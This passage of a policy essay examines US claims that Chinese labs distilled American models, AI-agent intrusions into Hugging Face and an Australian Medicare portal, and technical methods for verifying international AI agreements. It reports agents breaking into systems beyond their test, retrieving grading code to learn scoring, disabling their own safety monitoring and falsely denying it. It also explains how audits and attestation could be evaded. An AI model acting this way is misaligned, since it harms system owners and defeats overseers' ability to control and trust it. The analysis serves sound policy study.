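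This is good evidence if the records are as Anthropic describes them. Somebody could forge a name in a request, but it would be hard to keep up a false identity through millions of exchanges that also follow the right company's release schedule. Outsiders can read MiniMax's plans and the profiles of Moonshot's staff, but they can't see the traffic they would need to compare them with. Anthropic also says that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, but it did not name the company, so outsiders can't look for its owners in a company register.

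Some of the traffic may also have a more innocent explanation than distillation. Anthropic reports that the laboratories' engineers used Claude for everyday programming. It also reports that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Both practices would break Anthropic's terms, and the second would deceive Moonshot's customers, but an exchange becomes distillation only if the laboratory saves it and trains on it. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of them.

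The US government's evidence linking the distillation to Beijing is even weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies inferred government awareness in their advisory and presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarised their position as an accusation of tacit encouragement. That is a much smaller accusation than the one against the hackers of QTFY, whose employer had allegedly taken payments from a ministry.

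The accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government only partly corroborate one another. The US government's advisory draws on the companies' disclosures and repeats the detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch. OpenAI has its own evidence from its own servers, but it shares Anthropic's commercial interest in the outcome. A sceptical official in a third country would count the three accusers as somewhere between one and two independent sources.

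### Whether copying made Kimi K3 good

The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Their advisory gives no amounts and no source for this.

Anthropic's report, published two days later, is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim. The report describes campaigns against Claude's Opus models, which rank below Fable, and its account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. The overview in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. That case seems to be Zhipu's. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards. Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, or the agencies may have had their own intelligence, but the agencies have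 not said so.

Moonshot's best-known answer came from an employee, Randy Xian, who wrote on X on 23 July that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he joked. But Fable 5 was already on the market before 12 June, when the US government restricted it, and 1 July was the day it returned, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Moonshot therefore had more than a month between Fable's first release and K3's launch. That is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but developers mostly use another model's answers during fine-tuning, a final stage that can take weeks or less. Xian's reply is therefore a strong argument against the claim that K3 was trained on Fable's answers from the beginning, but a weak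 one against the claim that Moonshot used them in fine-tuning.

Independent experts also thought the American case was weak. Shen reported that several called the July accusations "political" and "reckless" on X. They said, correctly, that officials had offered no justification. They also argued that copying a model's output isn't theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in it. They had not examined K3's training to show that it was clean. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm in July that Moonshot had used distillation to build K3, though OpenAI accused Moonshot ten weeks later.

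K3's design is partly public. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about 50 billion of which are active for each token. Copying another model's answers doesn't provide an architecture like that, or the computers to train it. But the design doesn't show what data K3 was trained on, and Moonshot has not published that data.

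American officials have been inconsistent about how much a laboratory can achieve by copying. A memorandum on Chinese distillation that Kratsios released in April said that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with K3 ranking just behind the best American models by copying them.

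Anthropic has better evidence that distillation works in general. It reports that its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Other developers could repeat such experiments, but the results would show only that copying could explain a good model. The most direct evidence that a laboratory trained on what it collected concerns SenseTime, which, according to Anthropic, used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic would then have seen the work in its own records. Those records would not establish how much the resulting model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that none of the disclosures measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

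The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains a chronological error. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but most of the twelve came out later. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the alleged campaign had ended. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those updates and given the wrong dates. The Moonshot list has smaller oddities. It counts one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, and includes a model that OpenAI gives away for anyone to build on.

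The distillation may still have happened, but this gives critics something to quote and makes even sympathetic readers wonder whether anyone checked the rest.

There are better ways to test the third claim, that copying is the core of Chinese development. The agencies advised American companies to spoil the data by subtly altering their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company could also plant a harmless, distinctive mistake, record it with a third party, and check whether it later appears in a downloadable Chinese model. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide another test. The company said in October that they left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes. If the claim is right, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. The test won't be clean, because laboratories can switch to other American models and because Washington tightened access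 to chips in November.

### The replies

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave China's fullest official answer on 9 September, as reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. Distillation, the spokesperson argued, was a common way for models to learn from one another and "essentially a neutral technical approach" that developers everywhere used, including American ones. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard, and that the advisory was further evidence that Washington wanted technological hegemony and a monopoly over computing power. The spokesperson added that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

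The spokesperson's defence of distillation is mostly right, and the agencies acknowledge that the technique is legitimate. But the charge was fraud and breach of the terms on which the American companies sell access, and the spokesperson did not address false accounts, resellers or the conduct of any of the six companies. In July the ministry had also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That is quite likely, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. It isn't a close parallel, though, because nobody needs a false account to distil a model that is free to download.

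The companies have said much less. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered Global Times, a friendly newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) on 25 June. DeepSeek had given a partial answer, covering only R1 and OpenAI, when Nature reviewed its R1 paper in 2025. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though the web pages used for its base model would have contained some AI-written text.

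Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, defended the Chinese companies, telling Global Times that they had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven. The Global Times article also recalled that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to writers whose books it had used without permission, and quoted Elon Musk, who owns a competing laboratory, calling Anthropic guilty of stealing training data. This is a fair point about consistency, but it has no bearing on who used the accounts.

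The American industry is divided as well. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the signatories argued that policymakers should deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial measures and leave distillation alone. These companies have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Meta builds on distillation, as it said when it released a model in August.

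### No rule and no examiner

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and gain if governments restrict Chinese models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote to the senators, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well the company could defend its lead against China. In its February post, Anthropic also argued that the attacks strengthened the case for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. Fudan University (2026) highlighted that argument in a memo on the controversy. The accused companies have an equally plain interest in denying the accusations, since their reputations and possibly their access to foreign markets depend on it.

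Both sides can also argue about what the rule is. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Fraud with stolen cards is a crime whatever the law says about distillation, so the fraud claim has both the best evidence and the clearest rule behind it. American headlines focused mostly on technology theft, for which both the evidence and the law are weaker.

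Nobody is responsible for settling these disputes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has an entry for the September accusations in its public monitor of AI incidents. But the summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) is machine-written from news reports and carries a notice that it should not be treated as the organisation's view. An examiner who could read Anthropic's logs and Moonshot's training data could answer most of the open questions in this dispute, but each company would have to give its most valuable secrets to a body that its rival also trusted.

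### When the intruder is an AI agent

In the distillation dispute, everyone assumes that people at some company decided what to do. But in two other incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other people's systems, apparently without anyone telling them to.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been writing to one another on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI separately reported that on 19 July five agents had used other agents' work to run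 commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account in *AI #195* (November 2026).

Hugging Face could establish from its own servers that someone had got in and what they touched, but only OpenAI had the agents' messages and the test they were taking. Although METR's judgement is independent, its count of the agents and its view of the motive must therefore depend on records from the company it was investigating. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court can order a company to hand over its records, which may produce the fullest account yet, but a foreign government could not count on such an order.

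The other incident took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but the disclosures also show how much the victims depended on OpenAI to tell them.

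The International Law Commission's 2001 articles do not mention autonomous software. The most natural reading treats an AI agent as a tool, so its acts belong to its operator, and the usual rules apply to that operator. If a ministry or an army runs the agent, the state is responsible for its acts, even when it exceeds its instructions, because under the articles a state is responsible for what its own organs do in that capacity. If a private company runs it, the control test for hacking contractors applies, unless the state later adopts the act as its own.

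The legal standard for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had controlled the operations in which those abuses occurred. By that standard, neither OpenAI incident was an act of the United States. OpenAI was running its own test in July, and no public evidence suggests that any official ordered either intrusion.

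A government can still be at fault for what it lets happen. The court's judgment on the mines in Albanian waters held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against others, and the UN expert group of 2015 included a similar, non-binding rule in its list for cyberspace. Fault therefore depends on when officials found out. For the Medicare breach, that would mean establishing who, if anyone, in Washington knew before September.

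### How a rival would have read the same traces

Australia is a close ally of the United States, and Hugging Face is an American company, so neither had much reason to suspect an American intelligence operation. A Chinese model-sharing platform might have had more reason to suspect one if the 700 agents had broken into it instead.

Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of intruders that divided up the work and appeared to come from a leading American AI company. The traces that analysts normally use to tell groups apart would have been little help, because agents don't work set hours and can write new code for each job. Investigators would have had no working day to plot and perhaps no earlier malware to match. CVERC, China's virus response centre, has already treated Pentagon contracts as evidence against Microsoft and Lumen, and OpenAI has Pentagon contracts too.

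OpenAI would then have explained that its software had been taking a test and had gone further than intended. This would have been true, but a Chinese official would have had good reason to doubt it. An accident and a deniable operation leave similar traces on the victim's machines, so those traces have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The agents' messages about scoring do distinguish the two, but they would have been on the accused side's computers, and American officials could not easily have let Chinese investigators read them. METR's report would have helped less than it did in the United States, because METR is American and works with OpenAI's permission.

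The agents' own explanations would not settle a dispute over attribution. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and in one of them the agent falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Investigators can use what an agent wrote while it worked but should be wary of its later explanations.

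A rival could also make an argument about control that was not available in earlier cyber disputes. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which showed that Washington can give AI laboratories orders about their products. Beijing could say that a government with this much power over its laboratories is responsible for their agents. The argument fails under the 1986 test, because power over what a company may sell is not control of a particular break-in, but it would probably still persuade people unfamiliar with the judgment.

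The Medicare case would have looked worse, because health records are a standard target for spies and three months of silence looks like concealment. Beijing could easily have announced the breach first, with the agent's addresses and an account of what it took, leaving OpenAI to offer its innocent explanation after being accused. The incident channel agreed in September is meant for such situations, though its scope is still unclear.

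Similarly, if an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into an American health database and the laboratory admitted it three months later, American agencies might well describe the intrusion as likely to have had Chinese government awareness, a phrase they have used on weaker evidence.

Genuine accidents also give guilty governments a new excuse. A government that sends an AI agent to steal something can now claim that the agent acted on its own, and cite OpenAI's published cases as proof that this happens. That excuse would have sounded absurd before 2026, but an investigator would now have to rule it out, and could do so only with the operator's logs.

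## What evidence an AI agreement would produce and how each kind could be disputed

In the distillation dispute and the Hugging Face break-in, one side held the records that could have settled the argument and had no duty to show them to anyone. An agreement could create that duty, for example by requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and let monitors check it. For now, the evidence such a rule would produce can be judged only from written proposals, a few prototypes and the tracking tools that American export controls have brought into use.

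*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives monitors two tasks. They must confirm that each declared run is what the developer says it is, and that nobody is running anything undeclared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The second task is harder, because an undeclared run could be in any place the monitors don't cover.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected state, that state's permission, or rules about the chips themselves. The state is likely to claim that outsiders watching from a distance misread what they saw, and to worry about what else monitors are looking at if it lets them in.

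### Buildings and power lines

A government can start with satellite images, which show how big a data centre is, how much cooling equipment it has and how it connects to the grid. Analysts can turn this into a rough count of chips:

number of chips ≈ power supply ÷ power per chip, including its share of cooling

A site with 150 megawatts could run 100,000 chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, or 125,000 if each needs 1.2. A hundred thousand chips like those in the earlier example (10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of peak speed) would pass the limit in 29 days. The building would look much the same from above if the chips spent those 29 days answering chatbot users' questions instead.

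This technology is mature, and a rival can do little to stop it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept that such methods show the "broad shape" of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but find them of limited use for learning what the chips compute. The accused state would therefore say that the accuser had misread an ordinary cloud business, and it might well be right. Forgery is a smaller worry than misinterpretation. Colin Powell's satellite photographs of Iraq were real, but analysts misread them.

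Satellites would help even less if developers could split a run among many ordinary-looking sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Production, sales and customs records could feed a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could compare the register with the chips they find in data centres.

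Counting chips needs no new technology, but it has to be very accurate. If a register covered a million chips and was right about 99% of them, 10,000 would be unaccounted for, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. An accused state could say that the missing chips had failed and been scrapped, which does happen, so the agreement would have to require states to keep failed chips until someone has checked them.

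Chips already sold are a bigger problem because nobody has a complete list of where they have gone. Chinese-designed chips would not appear in Nvidia's records. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that in November 2026 American lawmakers wanted to know how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reportedly reached China. A register that starts with such gaps can show that a listed chip has moved, but can't show that every chip is listed.

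A Chinese official would also point out that the records came mostly from American and Taiwanese companies, which could add serial numbers for chips China never received. Matching serial numbers did not settle the mine case between the United States and Iran.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers announce large runs in advance and cloud companies check for that notice before renting out machines. This would produce customer records, though a developer could rent through a shell company or in a country outside the agreement.

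### Logs that somebody can check

A data centre's own logs come closest to showing what its chips did, and its operator could easily falsify them. *Re-execution* is the proposed remedy, in which monitors run a sample of the logged computations again on trusted hardware to check that the log is true. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a draft design by Naci Cankaya for a data centre that claims only to be answering users' queries:

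1. The fibre that carries answers out of the building passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics. One copy of the light goes to a computer that belongs to the rival state but sits inside the building.
2. That computer calculates a hash of each answer, signs it and sends out only the hash. The operator relays the message and recalculates the hash, so it can see that no secrets are leaving.
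3. The operator keeps the users' questions for an agreed period, with a general description of each.
4. The rival picks answers to audit, and the operator can't predict which.
5. In a sealed room, computers belonging to each side run the chosen jobs again and compare the hashes. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The rival has the hash from step 2, so it can detect any later change to the operator's records. It can't easily invent a mismatch in step 5, because the operator's computer does the same calculation beside it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a similar system, in which devices record evidence in advance and a random sample of it goes to isolated rooms for testing.

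The design does not yet work for training. Answering a question is a short job with a clear beginning and end, but in training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so checking one stretch could mean using the whole data centre to repeat it. The LessWrong post speculates that newer training methods, in which groups of chips work separately for long periods, might let monitors re-run one group's share, though the re-run would have to match the original bit for bit. Until somebody solves this, re-execution could show that chips declared to be answering questions really are, but it could hardly confirm the size of a declared training run.

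### How many mismatches make a violation

Even genuine logs sometimes fail the test because chips round off numbers. When thousands of results arrive in a different order, the rounding can change the last digit, and then the hashes don't match.

Suppose that 1% of a data centre's log entries are false, that monitors re-run 600 entries chosen at random, and that 0.1% of true entries fail to match for innocent reasons. For the cheat, the chance that any one re-run fails is

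0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

The 600 re-runs would then produce about 6.6 mismatches on average, compared with 0.6 for an honest operator. Chance moves both numbers up and down, so the monitors need a rule for how many mismatches count as a warning. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *k* mismatches in *n* re-runs, where *p* is the chance that one re-run fails:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

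| Mismatches needed for a flag | Chance of flagging the cheat | Chance of flagging an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 45% |
| 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 3 | 96% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 79% | under 0.1% |

Flagging an operator after a single mismatch catches nearly every cheat, but it also flags honest operators in almost half of their audits. With monthly audits, an honest country could expect five or six flags a year for each data centre, and people would soon stop taking them seriously. Under this rule, a cheat is only about twice as likely to be flagged as an honest operator. If a flag requires three mismatches, a cheat is about 40 times as likely to be flagged.

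Even with a threshold of three, a flag is too unreliable to count as proof, because an honest operator would have a 24% chance of at least one flag over twelve monthly audits. A larger sample reduces both false flags and missed cheating. If monitors re-ran 2,000 entries and set the threshold at eight, they would flag an honest operator about once in 900 audits and almost never miss the cheat.

The LessWrong post uses a simpler rule. If *n* random checks find no failures, the monitors can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the traffic is false. That bound is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.03% after 10,000. The rule is correct when honest work always reproduces exactly. If 0.1% of honest re-runs fail, 10,000 checks would turn up about ten mismatches at an honest site, so a clean result would almost never happen. The post's 0.03% bound therefore depends on engineers removing nearly all of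 the harmless mismatches.

The post also notes that the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A larger data centre can, however, hide more forbidden work within 1% of its total. A million chips running as in the earlier example would perform about 10²⁷ operations a month, so 1% of their work would add up to a forbidden run in about ten months. The cheat would have a 4% chance of passing each of nine or ten monthly audits, so it would almost certainly be caught. If only 0.1% of the entries were false, each audit would flag the cheat just 12% of the time, but the run would take eight years. For a fleet of this size, then, the 600-entry audit catches the cheating that matters. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that it may be hard to tell small violations from noise by sampling.

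These calculations generously assume that log entries are equal in size and that honest mismatches are independent. A cheater could hide a lot of compute in a few very large jobs, so monitors should sample entries in proportion to their reported compute. One faulty software update could also cause a dozen honest mismatches in a day. An accused state would blame such an update, and investigators would have to check whether there had been one.

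The calculations also assume that every false entry fails when monitors re-run it. But a cheat could log a permitted job that took six hours as having taken ten, and use the other four for something else. Re-running the job would reproduce its result, so the entry would pass. Baker and colleagues list tests against this kind of spoofing and better estimates of how long a job should take among the unsolved research problems.

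### Traffic and electricity

Monitors can also look for signs of training without seeing the computation. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a trained model to answer questions mostly send out text. Network taps can record this traffic, and power meters can show whether the electricity use fits the declared work. Monitors would learn what ordinary activity looks like at a site if the operator first let them watch some sample jobs.

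The rival would say that the monitors had misinterpreted the readings. This objection is reasonable because the signals only suggest what the chips were doing, and a state with good engineers could disguise them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that meters attached to chips can't reveal anything internal about the computation. According to the LessWrong post, one family of training methods has already reduced traffic between data centres by orders of magnitude, so the most obvious sign of a large run may weaken.

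Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. Engineers could join 128 chips with fast links and give the group only a slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for the data that training requires. This leaves less to dispute, because inspectors can examine a slow cable. But the slow connection restricts what an honest operator can do with expensive chips.

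Engineers have begun to build this equipment on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing similar devices on racks inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its results, including the failures. Both companies would benefit if governments bought such systems, so that team's reports will be stronger evidence than the companies' own descriptions. A rack also holds only dozens of chips, while the data centres that matter for an agreement hold a hundred thousand or more.

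### Chips that report on themselves

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip or device about what it is or what it ran. It is already in commercial use. According to Nvidia, in its version, part of a service named Fleet Intelligence, software on the customer's server requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs the measurements with a key whose authority traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

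The same system can estimate where a chip is. Nvidia's tool infers the country from attestation data and from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply comes back in 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. The best way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device at the approved location. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and MIRI's *Summary* of their report adds that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing it.

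On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for non-American companies that rent out its chips. The service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc. This makes attestation the most widely used of the hardware methods, though Nvidia offers it only for its two newest generations of chips. Passing attestation shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, and the location check shows roughly where the chip is. Neither shows what the chip has been computing, so for a rule on training runs, attestation would mainly help keep the chip register accurate.

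The signing key, the list of expected values and the service that gives the verdict all come from Nvidia, an American company that reports to the American government, so a rival would predictably object. Chinese experts could check that a signature was valid but not that Nvidia had signed only true statements.

### The H20 dispute

China raised a similar objection before any agreement existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, Associated Press). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

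There was little evidence for the charge. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator relied on American lawmakers' calls for tracking and on unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's chip tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Neither report mentions a specific flaw in the H20. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let sales of the chip resume, so China may have had commercial or diplomatic motives.

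In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. A Chinese buyer could therefore worry about a legally required backdoor even without believing that the chips contained a secret one.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that built-in controls are always dangerous because hackers can find them too. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The piece contrasted such controls with optional software that customers run themselves.

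That contrast has become harder to maintain. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By the end of November Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its tracking software.

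None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor. Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and Nvidia publishes the code of the part that runs on their machines, which can't change the machines' settings. Nvidia also doesn't offer attestation for the H20's generation of chips. Still, the regulator was right that tracking was technically close and that Washington wanted it.

Nvidia could not have proved its denial in any case because, according to the LessWrong post, there is no accepted way to show that a chip has no hidden functions. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that normal optical inspection would not reveal. American inspectors would have the same problem with a monitoring chip made in China. Bayes' rule implies that making an instrument more precise would do little to persuade a rival who distrusts it.

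Cankaya's design avoids the problem because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Each side uses its own computers, and only light passes between them. Both sides can take apart a glass splitter and see that it only splits light.

### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspectors are the least technical option. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. Arms control provides a strong precedent. For about two decades, American inspectors worked outside a missile factory in Russia and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked a plant in Utah.

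An inspector can confirm that the declared chips are in the building but can't see what they are computing, so inspections work best alongside the register and the logs. With enough warning, an operator could also move chips before inspectors arrived or borrow some to fill empty racks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill passed by a House committee in March 2026 mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced.

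The usual objection to inspectors is that they are spies, and there is some precedent for this. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services. The standard remedy is *managed access*, inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. In a data centre, inspectors might read serial numbers with customers' names covered and all screens off.

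Insiders can reveal things that inspectors would not see on a visit. A large training run involves many people, and any of them might report that it was undeclared or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people will know about violations.

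A single whistleblower is also easy to discredit. The accused state would say that the accuser had paid, threatened or planted the person, and others might believe it because they remember Curveball, the Iraqi defector who invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A whistleblower is more useful for telling inspectors which building to visit or which logged computations to re-run, because the results would not depend on the whistleblower's honesty.

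### Transparency and security

Most of these methods would require a government to let a rival closer to its most valuable technology. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side that nobody is cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack or catch up. If proving compliance requires a state to reveal more than it safely can, the two governments can't reach a deal even when both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

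Verifying an AI agreement could easily expose developers' secrets. To prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, a developer might have to open up its logs, its code and the trained model. A rival that stole a copy of the model would get much of the benefit of the training at almost no cost. After the distillation dispute, American companies would be reluctant to let Chinese computers into their data centres.

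The main reply is that a computer can check information without retaining it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a method in which one party runs a program, which both have inspected, on its own private data. The other party receives only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Unlike a human inspector, the program can discard everything except its answer. OpenMined, a nonprofit, tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. They inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each side can keep its data secret from the other, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge.

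The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes *confidential computing*, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China, because its designers did not intend it to withstand them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reached a similar conclusion. The demonstration was also an easy test because the three organisations involved wanted to cooperate. Amodo's and Lucid's trials are better evidence of what would happen if one side tried to cheat.

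Harack proposes adding a neutral data centre, guarded by both sides, to protect greater secrets. The developer's machines would produce hashes of their data as they worked. The developer would later bring the original data to the neutral site, where checking it against the hashes would show whether it was the same data. Nobody has built such a site for two rival powers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would make the site unnecessary, but the low-trust system overview keeps them as a fallback until they mature.

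These techniques hide what a chip computes, but they can't hide where the building is or roughly how many chips it contains. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the trade-off is worst for this basic information. A complete register of a rival's AI chips would also give a military planner a list of targets. Governments accepted a similar exposure in Cold War treaties that required each side to declare its missiles and bases, but both sides already had good satellite pictures of those sites.

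### How far the experts disagree

The main studies seem to disagree about whether verifying an AI agreement is feasible, partly because they answer different questions. After consulting experts on checks built into hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements, even very soon, if they allowed intrusive inspections. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first, and they call mutually trusted hardware for re-running jobs "a tall order". Their caution about the technology is more credible because both worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development and so has a motive to present a halt as enforceable.

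Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, and think states could build six largely independent layers of checks. But they expect that cheats could get around the layers based on chips and monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. So all three would probably agree that a treaty signed this month would depend on inspectors, informants and spies. They differ mostly in how much they expect the devices to add later.

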